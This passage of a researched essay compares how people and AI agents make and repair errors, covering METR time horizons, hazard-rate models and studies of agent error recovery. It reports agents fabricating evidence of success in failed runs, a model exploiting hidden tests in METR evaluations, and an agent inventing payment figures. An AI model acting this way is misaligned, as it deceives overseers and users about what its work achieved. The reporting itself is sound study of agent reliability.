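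Recent models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, another AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

The successors in the table may be more reliable than the models tested. The results also come from only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. They support the claim that higher success rates don't automatically make agents consistent, but they can't show how consistent today's agents are.

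### Would people score any better?

Rabanser and colleagues tested only AI models, so their results can't show that agents are less consistent or predictable than people. Testing people the same way would be hard, because a person who has fixed a bug once will remember how. METR can run an agent six times on the same task, and the agent will have no memory of its earlier attempts.

Radiology offers a closer comparison, because radiologists can reread scans they have forgotten. In Brady's example, experienced radiologists had major disagreements with their own earlier reports in 32% of cases. Experts can evidently be inconsistent too, though disagreeing with an earlier reading of a scan isn't the same as succeeding at a task one day and failing it the next.

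Panko's spreadsheet experiment allows a rough comparison of calibration between people and agents. The 35 students who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration by subtracting the average gap between confidence and results from 1, so the students would score at most 0.32. An agent that always claimed to be certain would score higher if it succeeded in more than 32% of its attempts. The students did only one task and had less experience than most professionals, but Panko found experienced developers overconfident too.

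## How does the chance of failure change as tasks get longer?

People and AI agents both fail more often at longer tasks, but on METR's tasks, people's success rate falls more slowly with length than agents' does. Several factors unrelated to error correction can also produce this pattern, so success rates alone don't establish that people are better at correcting their errors, although some analysts have taken them as a sign of it.

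### A constant hazard rate

In 2025, Ord proposed the simplest model of this decline, in which the hazard rate is constant. An agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

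The model also predicts horizons for higher success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, a 90% horizon of about an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

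The hazard would be constant if a task consisted of many steps, each with the same chance of ruining the whole task. Ord therefore took the constant-hazard model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord also observed that halving the hazard at every stage of a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve. METR had found that 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. Newer models therefore seemed to fail less throughout a task, not just at the start or the end.

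The constant-hazard model fitted people badly. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Under a constant hazard, the success rate would halve with every additional hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the rate only once each time the task length doubles, so the gap between the model and people's actual performance is much larger than Ord thought.

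### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time. If T is the 50% horizon, then:

chance of success at a task of length t = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At a k of 0.6, it falls by about a quarter each time the length of completed work doubles.

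Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents of the time. These estimates suggest that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while agents continue to fail at a higher background rate. Hamilton suggested that people are better at correcting errors, but cautioned that the data were limited. Larger models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower k.

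This analysis changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably do fall. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table compares Hamilton's value for people, the value around which Ord thought most agents clustered, and a constant hazard.

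| | k = 0.37 (people) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 1 (constant hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of T | 74% | 84% | 93% |
| Success at T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at ten times T | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 99% horizon if T is ten hours | 0.4 seconds | 31 seconds | 8.7 minutes |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but more failure on shorter ones. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, and the person has the lower k. The person would finish 20% of 100-hour tasks and the agent 6%, but the person would also fail 26% of one-hour tasks, compared with 16% for the agent.

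The 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds is unrealistic, since a person can hardly read a task's title in that time, let alone do the task. The fitted curve may describe people reasonably well near the middle, but it can't be trusted for tasks much shorter than T.

### Repair can leave k unchanged

A worker who repairs most errors can still have a constant hazard. In the repair formula, raising the share of errors repaired, r, from zero to 90% makes the 50% horizon ten times as long but leaves k at 1.

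Steady self-correction therefore increases T. Self-correction lowers k only if the worker gets better at avoiding or repairing errors as the task goes on, as a programmer might after writing tests that catch later bugs. This weakens Ord's original inference as well as Hamilton's, because a constant hazard for agents and a falling one for people don't show that agents repair little or that people repair a lot.

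### Mixing strong and weak workers

A group's hazard can also fall when each worker's hazard is constant. Suppose half of a group of workers have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of 100 hours, and nobody repairs errors. The group's success rate is 75% for one-hour tasks and 47% for ten-hour tasks.

About a quarter of the group fails in the first hour, but fewer than 1% of those still going after ten hours fail in the next hour, because almost all of the weak workers have dropped out by then. A Weibull curve fitted to the two success rates has a k of 0.42, close to Hamilton's value for people.

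Ord raised this possibility in 2025, before Hamilton's analysis. METR's human curve combines many people with different abilities, while each agent's curve describes a single model. Ord added in a footnote that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average hazard will also seem to fall, even for a single agent.

The human data therefore mix different people as well as different tasks, while the agent data mix only tasks. Because of this extra mixing, we should expect a lower k for people even if they repair errors no better than agents do. Nobody has calculated how much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 comes from the extra mixing, but the example of the two groups shows that all of it could.

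Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the hazard varies between tasks in the right way. The tasks could even have rising hazards. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within each task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, below Hamilton's estimates for leading agents.

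METR's repeated runs show that an agent's chance of success varies a lot from task to task. The GPT-5 agent got the same result in all six runs on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If every run had an even chance of success, that would happen on only about 3% of tasks. So for many tasks, the outcome depends mostly on whether the agent can do the task at all, and much less on whether it happens to make an error along the way.

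### Quitting, easy failures and badly timed tasks

Some people fail METR's tasks because they give up. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the time horizon, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to what METR wanted to measure. Quitting can make the curve flatter. For example, a person with a constant hazard who also abandons 20% of tasks, regardless of length, would succeed at 76% of tasks a tenth as long as their 50% horizon. That is close to the 74% in the table for a k of 0.37.

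Quitting doesn't explain why people do so well at very long tasks, because the same person would finish fewer than 1% of tasks ten times as long as their horizon. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest baseliners, that might explain it and would also lower k.

Agents also sometimes fail tasks that should take a person only seconds, perhaps because they misread an instruction or because the task itself is faulty. A chance of failure that comes with every task, whatever its length, makes the risk look especially high at the start of a task.

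In a research note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Both changed because METR's curve could drop more steeply without the easy failures.

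Errors in task lengths also flatten the curve, making success seem to depend less on length than it does. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks recorded as ten hours long therefore really take three, which raises the measured success rate at ten hours, and some recorded as one hour long also take three, which lowers the measured rate at one hour.

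Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which would distort the curve even if the times were correct. An agent's success rate would barely fall over that range, so an analyst who treated task length as time at risk would wrongly conclude that the agent became very unlikely to fail after the first two minutes.

### Running the same task several times

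Repeated runs can help distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of tasks. The test compares the chance of passing the same one-hour task twice with the chance of passing a two-hour task once. These chances are equal if the hazard is constant, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the hazard falls during a task, passing the two-hour task is more likely, because its second hour is safer than its first, while a second run of the one-hour task repeats the riskier first hour.

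The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as difficulty varies in the same way at every length. The 50% horizon for passing all r runs is shorter than the 50% horizon for passing a single run by a factor of r^(1/k). With four runs, it is four times shorter if the hazard is constant (k = 1) and about ten times shorter if k is 0.6.

Zhao cites an analysis in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured this factor in METR's data. Averaged across the models, the horizon for passing four times out of four was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises.

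Zhao's own analysis used two releases of METR's data and many ways of selecting tasks and runs. Its main tests gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Many of the estimates were imprecise, though, so this doesn't rule one out.

The evidence for a rising hazard is mixed. In METR's older data, Zhao estimated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer data, Zhao estimated a rising hazard for nine of the ten most capable models when using all tasks, but for none of the ten when using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

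Runs can also be related in ways the method doesn't allow for. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault ruins all of them, the agent will look more consistent than it is, and the estimated k will be too high. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign of this, though the test would often have missed a modest effect.

No comparable test exists for people, because they remember the tasks they have already solved. Hamilton's k for humans therefore still reflects a mixture of people and tasks, whose effects nobody has been able to separate.

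### Are long tasks harder from the first step?

All of these interpretations assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If it is harder, success rates for tasks of different lengths don't show how the hazard changes during any one task.

Zhao tested this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The model attempted a 24-step and a 48-step version of each chain, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got all of those 24 steps right in 87% of runs of the short version but only 72% of runs of the long one.

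The gap was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96. The biggest cause in both models appeared to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models had to find the right entry among more numbers, and they also wrote more as they worked.

In one experiment, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The model's error rate returned to that of a short task, so the later steps were no harder in themselves. A real agent, however, would need some way to verify its intermediate result before restarting from it.

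These were small models doing arithmetic, whereas METR's agents write and test software. Still, a ten-hour software task may well come with more files and longer instructions than a one-hour task, which could make even the first step harder. A high k from repeated runs could then mean that long tasks are harder throughout, rather than that agents get worse as they go on. To find out, METR would have to give agents tasks that begin the same way but differ in length, and record at fixed points whether the agents are still on track.

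The success curves don't yet show that an agent's chance of failing at any given moment rises or falls as it works. They also can't show that people are better than agents at repairing errors, because that requires measuring the repairs directly.

### The 99% horizon

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a huge difference at high reliability. METR uses a logistic curve:

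chance of success at a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

The parameter b controls how steeply success falls. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, and slightly better by one measure. Yet according to Ord, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. For the agent in the table with a k of 0.6, that would be about ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before considering the data, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

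Testing more curves has not settled the matter. In his note for METR, Barry tried a dozen methods on Claude Opus 4.6, including the Weibull curve and simple rolling averages. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. He then checked how well each method predicted results on tasks it had not used. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, and several other methods, including the Weibull, did almost as well. If a separate steepness for each model doesn't improve predictions, small differences between the k values of individual agents probably mean little.

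These values are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be as low as a person's. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a k similar to that of other agents, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be due to noisy data. There was little data at the relevant lengths, since METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

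Even the 80% horizon is disputed. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This gave a horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but under a minute on tasks picked at random, because a few very hard tasks are enough to keep the success rate on random tasks below 80%.

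Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation between tasks, because METR fits it to every attempt at every task. Barry built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty. That probably explains at least part of the gap, but since two statisticians got such different results from similar data, there is little hope of using it to estimate a 99% horizon.

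Fits to newer models have not resolved this. Nguyen and Fithian covered 26 AI models, ending with Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve predicted success better, but they did not estimate how the hazard changes within a task. Their data also predate METR's harder tasks.

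Cheating also makes newer results harder to fit, because changing the curve can't settle which runs count as successes. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR caught the model exploiting its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In some runs, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. When METR counted such runs as successes, the model's horizon went beyond the range METR considers reliable. When it counted them as failures, the horizon was much shorter.

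Measuring directly would avoid extrapolation, but it would take many more tasks. In his note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. That agrees with a simple calculation. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that its failure rate was below 1%. METR's whole set in early 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

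## How often do AI agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents repair errors by going through recorded runs step by step. The more capable agents repaired between about a sixth and two-thirds of the errors they faced. Much of that spread comes from differences in which errors the researchers counted and what they accepted as a repair. These differences also make it hard to say whether agents repair errors more or less often than people do.

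### After the first mistake

The largest of these studies, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labelled 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. About three-quarters of the runs came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands. Most of the rest came from SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, and 102 involved analysing biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

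Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake. They never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of them. Agents that did notice had usually just seen an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues call these findings "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The rates also leave out runs that went wrong gradually, without one clear mistake, which made up about 43% of all failures. Counting those as failures to recover would lower the recovery rate from 30.5% to about 20%.

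*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, most of them from 2025. Agents succeeded in 610 runs, and in 71% of those they had recovered from at least one error. If every failed run also contained an error, agents recovered fully in about 27% of the runs in which they made one. That is close to Rahman and colleagues' figure, but both groups drew on public collections of Terminal-Bench runs, so their samples may overlap.

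In the failed runs, the agent typically made the decisive error at step 7, and after half of these errors it had at most one more step in which it could still recover. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without any message. The agent assumed it had worked, built an entire website in the wrong folder, and saw an error only at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project.

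Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts. Agents that couldn't recover rarely stopped to report the failure. In 26% of failed runs, they fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run was already beyond repair.

### Feedback from the environment

In Rahman and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which the researchers classify as computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The overall rate of 30.5% therefore depends heavily on the mix of runs. It would have been about 45% with equal numbers of runs from these two benchmarks.

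Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects often come with tests, which can reveal a mistake that the agent missed and then confirm that the repair worked. In the terminal tasks, an agent could notice a mistake but had fewer ways to check whether its repair had worked.

This is plausible, but Terminal-Bench tasks may also be harder. The study counts a recovery only if the agent solves the whole task, so an agent that repairs its first mistake and then gets stuck on something else is counted as not recovering. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same tasks with and without tests.

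Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues found that visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents changed their plan, they often kept the false belief that had caused the problem, like the reactor crews who explained away readings that contradicted their diagnosis.

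An AI model labelled the data in this study, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. Wang and colleagues report that no response fully removed an error, but they chose only failed runs and traced the error that led to each failure, so successful repairs were very unlikely to appear.

### Do errors cause more errors?

In Rahman and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after an incorrect one. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Agents were therefore 11 to 14 times as likely to get a step wrong after an incorrect step, and the researchers conclude that errors spread through a run.

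A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if no error affected any later step. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error in nine runs out of ten and a 50% chance in the tenth. Across all the runs, about 4% of the steps that follow a correct step would be wrong, compared with 43% of the steps that follow a wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges to sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

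In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues tested the causal claim directly. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They then checked whether the model correctly added the next number to the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against it.

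The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models performed almost perfectly when a long record contained no errors, but errors in the record still made them worse. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely, which after a record full of mistakes is likely to be another mistake.

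Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, avoided this effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because developers train such models by rewarding correct answers, which makes them less inclined to imitate the preceding text. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Asking a model to recheck its earlier total did not reliably solve the problem.

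Reasoning training has also made an older result less relevant. *The Horizon Gap* cites a well-known 2023 finding that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information. The models tested predated reasoning training, so the finding doesn't show what today's agents can do, especially when they can run a test or look something up.

One error can still lead to others in a reasoning agent, because real tasks involve more than a list of past answers. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder was mistaken about where it was, and every page it added left more to move. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return both its files and its own record to an earlier point, while keeping notes on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks with feedback after each submission, agents that could go back completed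 more tasks than agents that could only repair the current state, which soon stopped improving. But going back can't undo actions outside the agent's workspace, such as sending a message or making a payment.

### Wrong plans and distant errors

People notice slips more readily than wrong plans, and agents also seem to repair slips more readily. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. Six models attempted 184 long tasks, most of which involved more than one application, and failed 619 times. For each failure, the researchers identified the error behind it, restored the computer to its state just after the error or up to 25 steps later, and had the same model continue from there.

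Without a hint, the models showed awareness of the error in only 19.8% to 37.7% of these attempts. The average number of steps they took to notice it ranged from 9 for GPT 5.5 to 42 for EvoCUA-32B, a smaller open model. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered and completed the task in 24% of its attempts, and GPT 5.5 did so in 22%. The three weakest models recovered in less than 5%.

When the attempt began right after the error, the models recovered 48 times without a hint. Thirty-three of these recoveries were from execution errors, such as a misplaced click, although only 118 of the 619 failures had started with one. None of the 48 involved a planning error. A misplaced click usually shows up on the next screen, but the screen can look normal while the agent follows a wrong plan.

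Older errors were harder to recover from. The agents could see only their 20 latest screenshots, and no model recovered from an error made 25 steps earlier. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, since at most eight of those attempts involved GPT 5.5. Still, errors often became visible only many steps after they were made. In one task, an agent skipped seven real subscription payments and made up charges instead. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

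When the error was in a different application, agents went back to it in only 33% of attempts and otherwise patched whatever was on the screen. When told where the error was, they went back in 93% of attempts, but only about one in ten of the agents that went back completed the task.

Hu and colleagues also found that recovery is partly a separate skill. Training a small model on more examples of successful work raised its success rate on new attempts from 9% to 14%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training it on examples of recovery instead raised the recovery rate to 10%.

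### When somebody points out the error

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether pointing out an error is enough for an agent to recover from it. The study used 129 errors that ten open models had made in simulated customer service and other tasks involving software tools. In a typical case, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reported success. The researchers recreated the situation immediately after each error and had 12 models take over. To recover completely, a model had to undo the error, avoid new damage and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to follow the company's rules and tell the customer what had happened.

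| Help given to GPT-6.1-sol, the best model | Error undone | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% |
| Given guidance on how to repair it | 43% | 27% |

In SecondChance, pointing out that an error existed, or where it was, made almost no difference for most models. Instructions for repairing it helped much more. In Hu and colleagues' study of desktop agents, by contrast, the location alone roughly doubled the recovery rate of the three strongest models, from 18% to 37%. The desktop agents may have gained more because the evidence was often in another application or no longer in view, whereas the models in SecondChance could read the whole record.

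Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a repair for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 could not be repaired, and left the other 57 undecided. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 54% of its attempts on the repairable errors it faced. Twelve of the 57 errors with a known repair were never corrected by any model.

The study also shows that task success is a poor measure of repair. On tasks involving personal apps, models succeeded 84 times but left the original error in place in 40 of those cases. One such error was a duplicate payment. If researchers measured only task completion, they would count that run as a recovery even though the account holder would still be missing the money.

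### Counting every error

The highest repair rates come from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which counted all the errors its researchers could find in both successful and failed runs. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. Two AI models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked each one. The study counted an error as repaired once the agent had removed the resulting problem, even if the agent didn't finish the task.

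By this standard, agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks, with rates between 46% and 66% for the three models tested. On web tasks, an agent running GPT-5 repaired 33%, though the researchers may have missed some repairs because the web records contained no screenshots.

In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent gave no sign of having noticed the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after it has the information it needs, then choose the right product. Agents can therefore repair more of their errors than they visibly notice.

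Small differences in how errors are counted can change the repair rate a lot. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts at the same thing as one error. *ReflectPO* (2026) counts each wrong step separately and reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from 18.7% of them. If an agent repairs one slip and then enters the same failing command nine times before giving up, its repair rate is 50% by Duan and colleagues' method and 10% by *ReflectPO*'s.

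### Why these rates don't match the human ones

The table sets some of these results beside two of the human ones.

| Who | Errors counted | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searching a database | All errors | Noticing the error | 86% |
| Airline crews | All errors an observer saw | Responding to the error | About 55% |
| Agents on desktop tasks (Duan and colleagues) | All errors found in the record | Undoing the error | 55% |
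| Agents on mostly terminal and coding tasks (Rahman and colleagues) | The first serious mistake in a run | Solving the task | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Hu and colleagues) | Errors that had already ruined a run | Completing the task on another attempt | 24% |
| GPT-6.1-sol (Dokme and colleagues) | Selected errors by other models | Undoing the error and finishing the task properly | 16% |

The top and bottom rows use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show that people are five times as good at dealing with errors. Suppose a worker makes ten errors in one job, undoes nine of them, and fails because of the tenth. Duan and colleagues' method would give this worker a repair rate of 90%. A study that examined only the error behind each failure would give 0%, and so would one that measured whether the worker completed the job.

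Choosing only failed runs has an especially large effect on the measured recovery rate. GPT 5.5 failed 27 of Hu and colleagues' 184 tasks. Suppose it had made a serious error in half of the 184. It would then have recovered in 65 of those 92 tasks, or 71%. The study would have left out all 65, and its recovery rate of 22% would describe only further attempts at errors the model had already failed to repair. The 71% is only an illustration, because nobody has counted GPT 5.5's errors in the tasks it completed.

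The human rates also include many trivial slips, whereas Rahman and colleagues excluded any error that didn't threaten the task. In Allwood's experiment, people noticed slips much more often than wrong methods, so excluding slips would have lowered their rate considerably. Agents may also correct some errors in their written reasoning before they act, which a study that counts only actions would miss.

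Most of the laboratory rates for people measure how often they notice their errors, while most of the agent rates measure how often agents repair errors or complete the whole task, which is harder than noticing.

Finally, the people were doing different work. Those searching a database saw the result almost at once, whereas an agent on a long task may see no sign of an error for ten steps or more. Human rates range from zero, for the nurses giving medicines, to over 90%, and every agent rate in the table falls between the two. The match between the two 55% rates is a coincidence, because a crew could respond to an error without undoing it.

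### An experiment that would allow a comparison

A fair test would give people and agents the same jobs, with the same instructions and tools and no help from colleagues. Researchers could recruit programmers and bookkeepers who do similar work for a living and set jobs of about three hours each. Software would record every change to the files, and the researchers would analyse every run, whether it succeeded or failed.

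People and agents may make different errors, and one group's could be easier to repair, so each job should also contain a few traps likely to produce the same error in both. For example, two customers could have nearly identical names, or one column of a spreadsheet could be in thousands while the others are in single units. Traps have an advantage over SecondChance's method of handing over a run that has already gone wrong, because people and agents would be dealing with their own errors.

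Half of the runs would include automatic tests and half would not. For example, if people did better than agents only without tests, that would suggest agents depend on feedback from their environment more than people do.

The people labeling the errors should see only the changes to the files, so that they don't know whether a person or an agent made them. They would classify each error as a slip, a lapse or a mistake, and record whether the worker undid it before handing in the job and how long that took. Comparing how often people and agents notice their errors would be harder, because agents often write down their reasoning and people usually don't, and asking people to think aloud may make them more careful. The main result should therefore be the share of errors that remain in the finished work.

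Suppose people repair 70% of their errors and agents repair 60%. A study would need about 350 errors from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat more because errors by the same worker are related. At two errors per job, the human group would need about 175 jobs, or 525 hours of paid work. If researchers kept the jobs private, they could test each new model against the same human results.

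## How can a worker who makes mistakes keep going for days?

A worker can keep going for days if very few errors both escape repair and ruin the job. Let e be the number of errors an hour, u the share that remain unrepaired, and f the share of unrepaired errors that end the task. Task-ending failures then arrive at a rate of e × u × f an hour, so:

mean time to a task-ending failure = 1 / (e × u × f)

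Someone who handles 100 small items an hour and gets 5% of them wrong makes five errors an hour. If 10% of these errors go uncorrected, and 5% of the uncorrected errors end the task, the worker has 0.025 task-ending failures an hour, or one every 40 hours on average. The chance of working t hours without such a failure is exp(−t/40), which is about 82% for an eight-hour day.

| Errors an hour (e) | Left unrepaired (u) | Share of those that end the task (f) | Mean time to failure | Chance of finishing an 8-hour day | Chance of finishing a 40-hour week |
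|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 4 hours | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 40 hours | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 400 hours | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 400 hours | 98% | 90% |

The last two rows show that repairing 99% of errors instead of 90% helps as much as making a tenth as many errors. For people, improving repair is usually easier than making fewer errors, because experience roughly halves their error rates and then stops helping much, but an employer can always add another check.

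The 5% for f is plausible for office work. In the spreadsheet audits by Powell and colleagues, 4 of 117 errors (about 3%) changed a result by more than 100%. The 10% for u is harder to reach. A person who searches a finished spreadsheet finds about 60% of its errors, so one review leaves 40%. Even if reviewers miss errors independently, two reviews leave 16%, so reaching 10% takes a third, which leaves 6%.

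The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, which nobody has confirmed for people or for agents. The worker in the second row has an even chance of lasting about 28 hours. If the hazard fell over the task, with the k of 0.6 that Ord thought typical of agents, a worker with the same half-life would finish only 72% of eight-hour days. If it rose, with a k of 1.6, the worker would finish 91%. The formula also treats unrepaired errors as harmless unless they end the task. This worker leaves about 20 unrepaired errors in a 40-hour week, and some could make later errors more likely or harder to fix.

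Very different workers can last equally long. A worker who made an error only every two hours but never repaired any would also last 40 hours on average.

### Crews, slack and inspection teams

Most skilled people don't have to reach a low u and f by themselves. Colleagues catch some of their errors, and reversible actions keep other errors from ending the task. A programmer who saves every version can go back to yesterday's, and an accountant can cancel a wrong entry with a second one. Slack, meaning spare time or resources, also helps, because a lost day matters much less if the deadline is a week away.

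Airlines use all of these safeguards. Merritt and Klinect report about three crew errors per flight. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, has counted a little over one accident per million flights in recent years, or nearly three million crew errors per accident. Even if crew errors caused every accident, u × f would be less than one in two million, compared with one in 200 for the office worker. The comparison is rough because the cockpit observations date from 2006 or earlier, and a flight can fail without an accident, for example by landing at the wrong airport.

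Flight crews have a second pilot and air traffic controllers to catch errors, and they load extra fuel when bad weather might close the destination airport. They also catch other people's errors, such as a dispatcher's wrong fuel figure. Training may help too. Continental Airlines taught its pilots about the errors observers had recorded in 1996, and by 2000 approaches outside the airline's limits had fallen by 70%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

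Software companies inspect code in teams because one inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. Panko says the teams usually have three to five people or more. Panko's figures for single inspectors can be used to estimate the share of errors a team will find, if each member searches separately and the errors one member misses are unrelated to those the others miss.

| Kind of error | Found by one inspector | Found by three | Found by five |
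|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| Typical for code | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Hard | 10% | 27% | 41% |

If a program started with equal numbers of each kind, about three-quarters of the errors that got past five inspectors would be hard ones. Adding inspectors therefore helps less and less, because the remaining errors are the ones most people miss. Real teams may do better than these calculations if they discuss what they see, or worse if they copy one another's assumptions.

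### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested second checks more directly. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines in a simulation that contained planted errors. Nurses working alone detected 66.3% of the errors, while pairs in which each nurse checked the medicine separately detected 77.7%.

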